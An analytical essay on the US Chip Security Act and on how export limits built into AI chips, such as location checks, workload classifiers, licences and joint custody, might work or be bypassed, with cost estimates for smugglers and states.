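The US Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported AI chips go. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and on-site audits would qualify. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists inspections, statements by companies and location signals as the options. The bill could therefore become law without creating any hardware-enforced restriction.

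The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had said privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about his account. Some supporters also have an interest in the bill. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report, lists three companies that endorsed the bill and develop location technology themselves.

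In October, MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia about possible uses of its existing Fleet Intelligence program, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). By mid-November, Nvidia had not publicly confirmed that the technology to meet the bill's requirements exists. Such software would restrict a chip's holder only if the chip stopped working normally without it. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export-control programmes, according to Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026).

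In July, lawmakers moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them to the bill. One of the other two measures would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. On 9 December, RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) reported that the bill's text would tighten limits on chip exports to China. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

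### What makes AI chips easier to protect

AI accelerators are rare enough that a government could keep a register of them, which would be unworkable for DVD players. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023.

Large clusters are also hard to hide. If each chip draws 500 watts, 100,000 chips draw 50 megawatts, not counting cooling. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre, although power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation.

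Inspectors who can enter the building can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a holder has tampered with 5% of the chips in a large cluster, leaving visible marks. If inspectors pick 60 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one altered chip. If the holder has altered only one chip in 1,000 to build a bridge between clusters, the same inspection has about a 6% chance of finding one. Rehman points out that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits, which would give a holder time to move evidence before the auditors arrive. Random or very short-notice checks would avoid this.

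A manufacturer could also put more pressure on holders to install updates than Sony can put on PlayStation owners. Under Petrie and colleagues' proposal, a chip might stop working altogether if its holder did not update the guarantee processor about every three months. The deadline helps only while the code that enforces it is intact.

If a chip has a working life of three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, an attacker who takes a year to defeat its limit loses a third of that life. But customers who can't legally buy the next generation may keep their chips for longer, so they would lose a smaller share of the chip's life to the same delay.

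A modification that makes chips slightly less reliable is a much bigger problem for someone running thousands of them together than for the owner of one console. If it makes each chip fail once every 1,000 days, the owner of a single chip may never notice. A cluster of 10,000 would average ten of these failures a day, in addition to its ordinary ones, and each could interrupt a training run.

### What makes them harder to protect

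Microsoft wanted an Xbox One modification to cost $600, which would be 1.2% of the price of an AI chip, assuming the chip sells for $50,000. Buyers of AI chips can therefore justify laboratory work that no console owner would pay for.

States have laboratories that, according to Ansari, can open chips, probe the wiring and edit circuits with a focused ion beam. O'Gara and colleagues report that the equipment is getting cheaper. A state can also afford to ruin chips while it learns, since a hundred would cost $5 million at the assumed price.

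The times to break in the public record are a poor guide to how long a limit would last against a state, since they mostly show when someone chose to disclose a break. A state would have no reason to publish what it found. A chip maker that never heard about the flaw would fix it only by chance, and a government might go on relying on the limit for years after a rival had defeated it.

Chip holders in China would also have little to fear from an American manufacturer's lawsuit if their own government approved of the work.

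The third premise is therefore true for a state, and probably understates the problem. It is doubtful for a large company that operates openly in the United States. Such a company may have the skill, but it needs to buy the next generation of chips and has far more to lose in court than a teenager who installs a modchip.

### Four rules and their nearest precedents

Location reports most resemble remote attestation, and researchers have repeatedly extracted attestation signing keys from enclaves. Someone who extracted an AI chip's key could load it onto another device near the timing server and use that device to answer the server while the chip was abroad.

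A stolen key would do less damage to a chip location register than it did to the Secret Network. One compromised machine exposed that whole network, but each chip would have to respond to the register separately, so one stolen key would hide only one chip.

Estimating a chip's location from reply times also has weaknesses. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Internet routes are usually indirect, and a regulator who assumes half that speed will place the chip within 500 kilometres. A chip on a private, direct line could then be twice as far away as the regulator thinks. Slow replies don't help a cheat in the same way, because the regulator can treat any chip that fails to prove its location as missing. But that rule could also count the chips of honest holders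 with slow connections as missing, and some of the most secure data centres are not connected to the internet at all.

Limits on particular workloads most resemble Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter, since both have to recognise a forbidden calculation from its behaviour. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to fool them. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were forbidden, and a classifier was right 95% of the time on both forbidden and permitted jobs, it would catch 95 forbidden jobs, miss five and wrongly flag 495 permitted ones. A chip holder trying to evade the classifier could add irrelevant calculations or split the work into smaller jobs. Training BLOOM, a language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which could in theory be presented as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each.

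AI training is harder to recognise than mining, but a regulator could study records from a whole cluster for months without telling the operator which jobs looked suspicious. Nvidia lacked this advantage because miners could tell at once when its limiter had acted. A rule that only counts operations would not require the regulator to recognise training at all. The H100 already has counters that could be adapted for this, but according to Ansari, they were built for finding faults, and firmware can access them.

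Operating licences work somewhat like pay-TV subscriptions, because the customer has to keep getting something from the supplier. The licences are harder to forge, though. A pirate who opened one pay-TV card got the secret needed to make more, whereas a chip needs to hold only a public key, which can't sign new licences. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence that also names a particular chip and carries a number that must rise with each new licence, so that the holder can't copy it to other chips or use it again.

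In another respect, a chip licence is weaker than pay-TV encryption. A broadcaster withholds the keys to the picture, and a receiver without them shows only noise. A chip already contains everything it needs to calculate, and the licence supplies only permission. If an attacker makes the chip skip the licence check, the supplier has nothing left to withhold. The supplier also can't fix a flawed check inside the processor by posting a $10 replacement.

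The last type of rule would place chips under state custody or joint control. Petrie and colleagues describe settings in which a group of governments would have to approve certain large training runs or changes to the rules. The nearest precedent is the permissive action link, which locks a nuclear weapon until someone enters codes that are held elsewhere.

A nuclear weapon can sit in a bunker for decades, but AI chips run hot all day and need maintenance. Sealed enclosures would make repairs harder, and even a low rate of false alarms would produce many of them in a large cluster. If one enclosure in 10,000 wrongly detected tampering each day, a cluster of 100,000 separately enclosed chips would have ten false alarms daily. If every alarm destroyed a chip, the operator would lose about 3,650 chips a year.

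The nuclear locks also had to hold only until soldiers could recover the weapon. A rival state would guard the chips in its own data centres, so Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on its territory after 1991, is a closer comparison than an American base. The estimated delay in Ukraine's case was 12 to 18 months. The same delay would use up a third to a half of a chip's life if the chip lasts three years, whereas the warheads would have been just as dangerous afterwards. The IAEA's inspections fit this situation better than the locks do, because they are designed to detect cheating at facilities the state owns, but they work only where the state has agreed to let inspectors in.

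### What a bypass is worth to a smuggler

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik. Each percentage point of markup on that amount would bring in $25 million.

Suppose that an eight-chip server costs $400,000 and that smugglers add 20%. (The price, the markup and the bypass costs below are assumptions.) Each chip then represents $50,000 of hardware and $10,000 of markup, and $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers with 50,000 chips. Suppose also that these chips have a limit that makes them useless in China, and that finding a way round it costs $10 million. An easy method then costs $500 per chip, and a method that needs a laboratory costs $15,000. The average cost per chip, including the search, depends on how many chips the smugglers sell:

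| Chips | Easy method | Laboratory method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,500 | $115,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,500 | $25,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,500 | $16,000 |
| 50,000 | $700 | $15,200 |

The easy method pays for itself after about 1,050 chips. The laboratory method never does, because it costs more per chip than the $10,000 markup, even if the search is free. The markup also has to cover shipping, false paperwork and the risk of prison, so a real smuggler would need to sell more chips to break even.

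But the limit would itself change the markup. If unlocked chips became scarce and buyers paid an extra 50%, or $25,000 more per chip, the laboratory method would break even at 1,000 chips. A state buying for its own use would not need a markup. Unlocking 50,000 chips in the laboratory would cost $760 million, adding about 30% to the price of the hardware. A government with no other source of comparable chips might accept that.

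Even an attacker who can afford to unlock the chips may not have enough time. If the laboratory method occupies one workstation for a week per chip, finishing 50,000 chips within a year would take about 960 workstations. Ansari's judgement that physical attacks by states "do not scale" is persuasive for an attack this slow. It would not hold for an attack as quick as TEE.fail, which took about 15 minutes per server processor but did not have to defeat a limit inside an AI chip. If such a limit could be defeated as quickly, and a single treatment unlocked a whole server, one team working around the clock could unlock all 6,250 servers in about 65 days.
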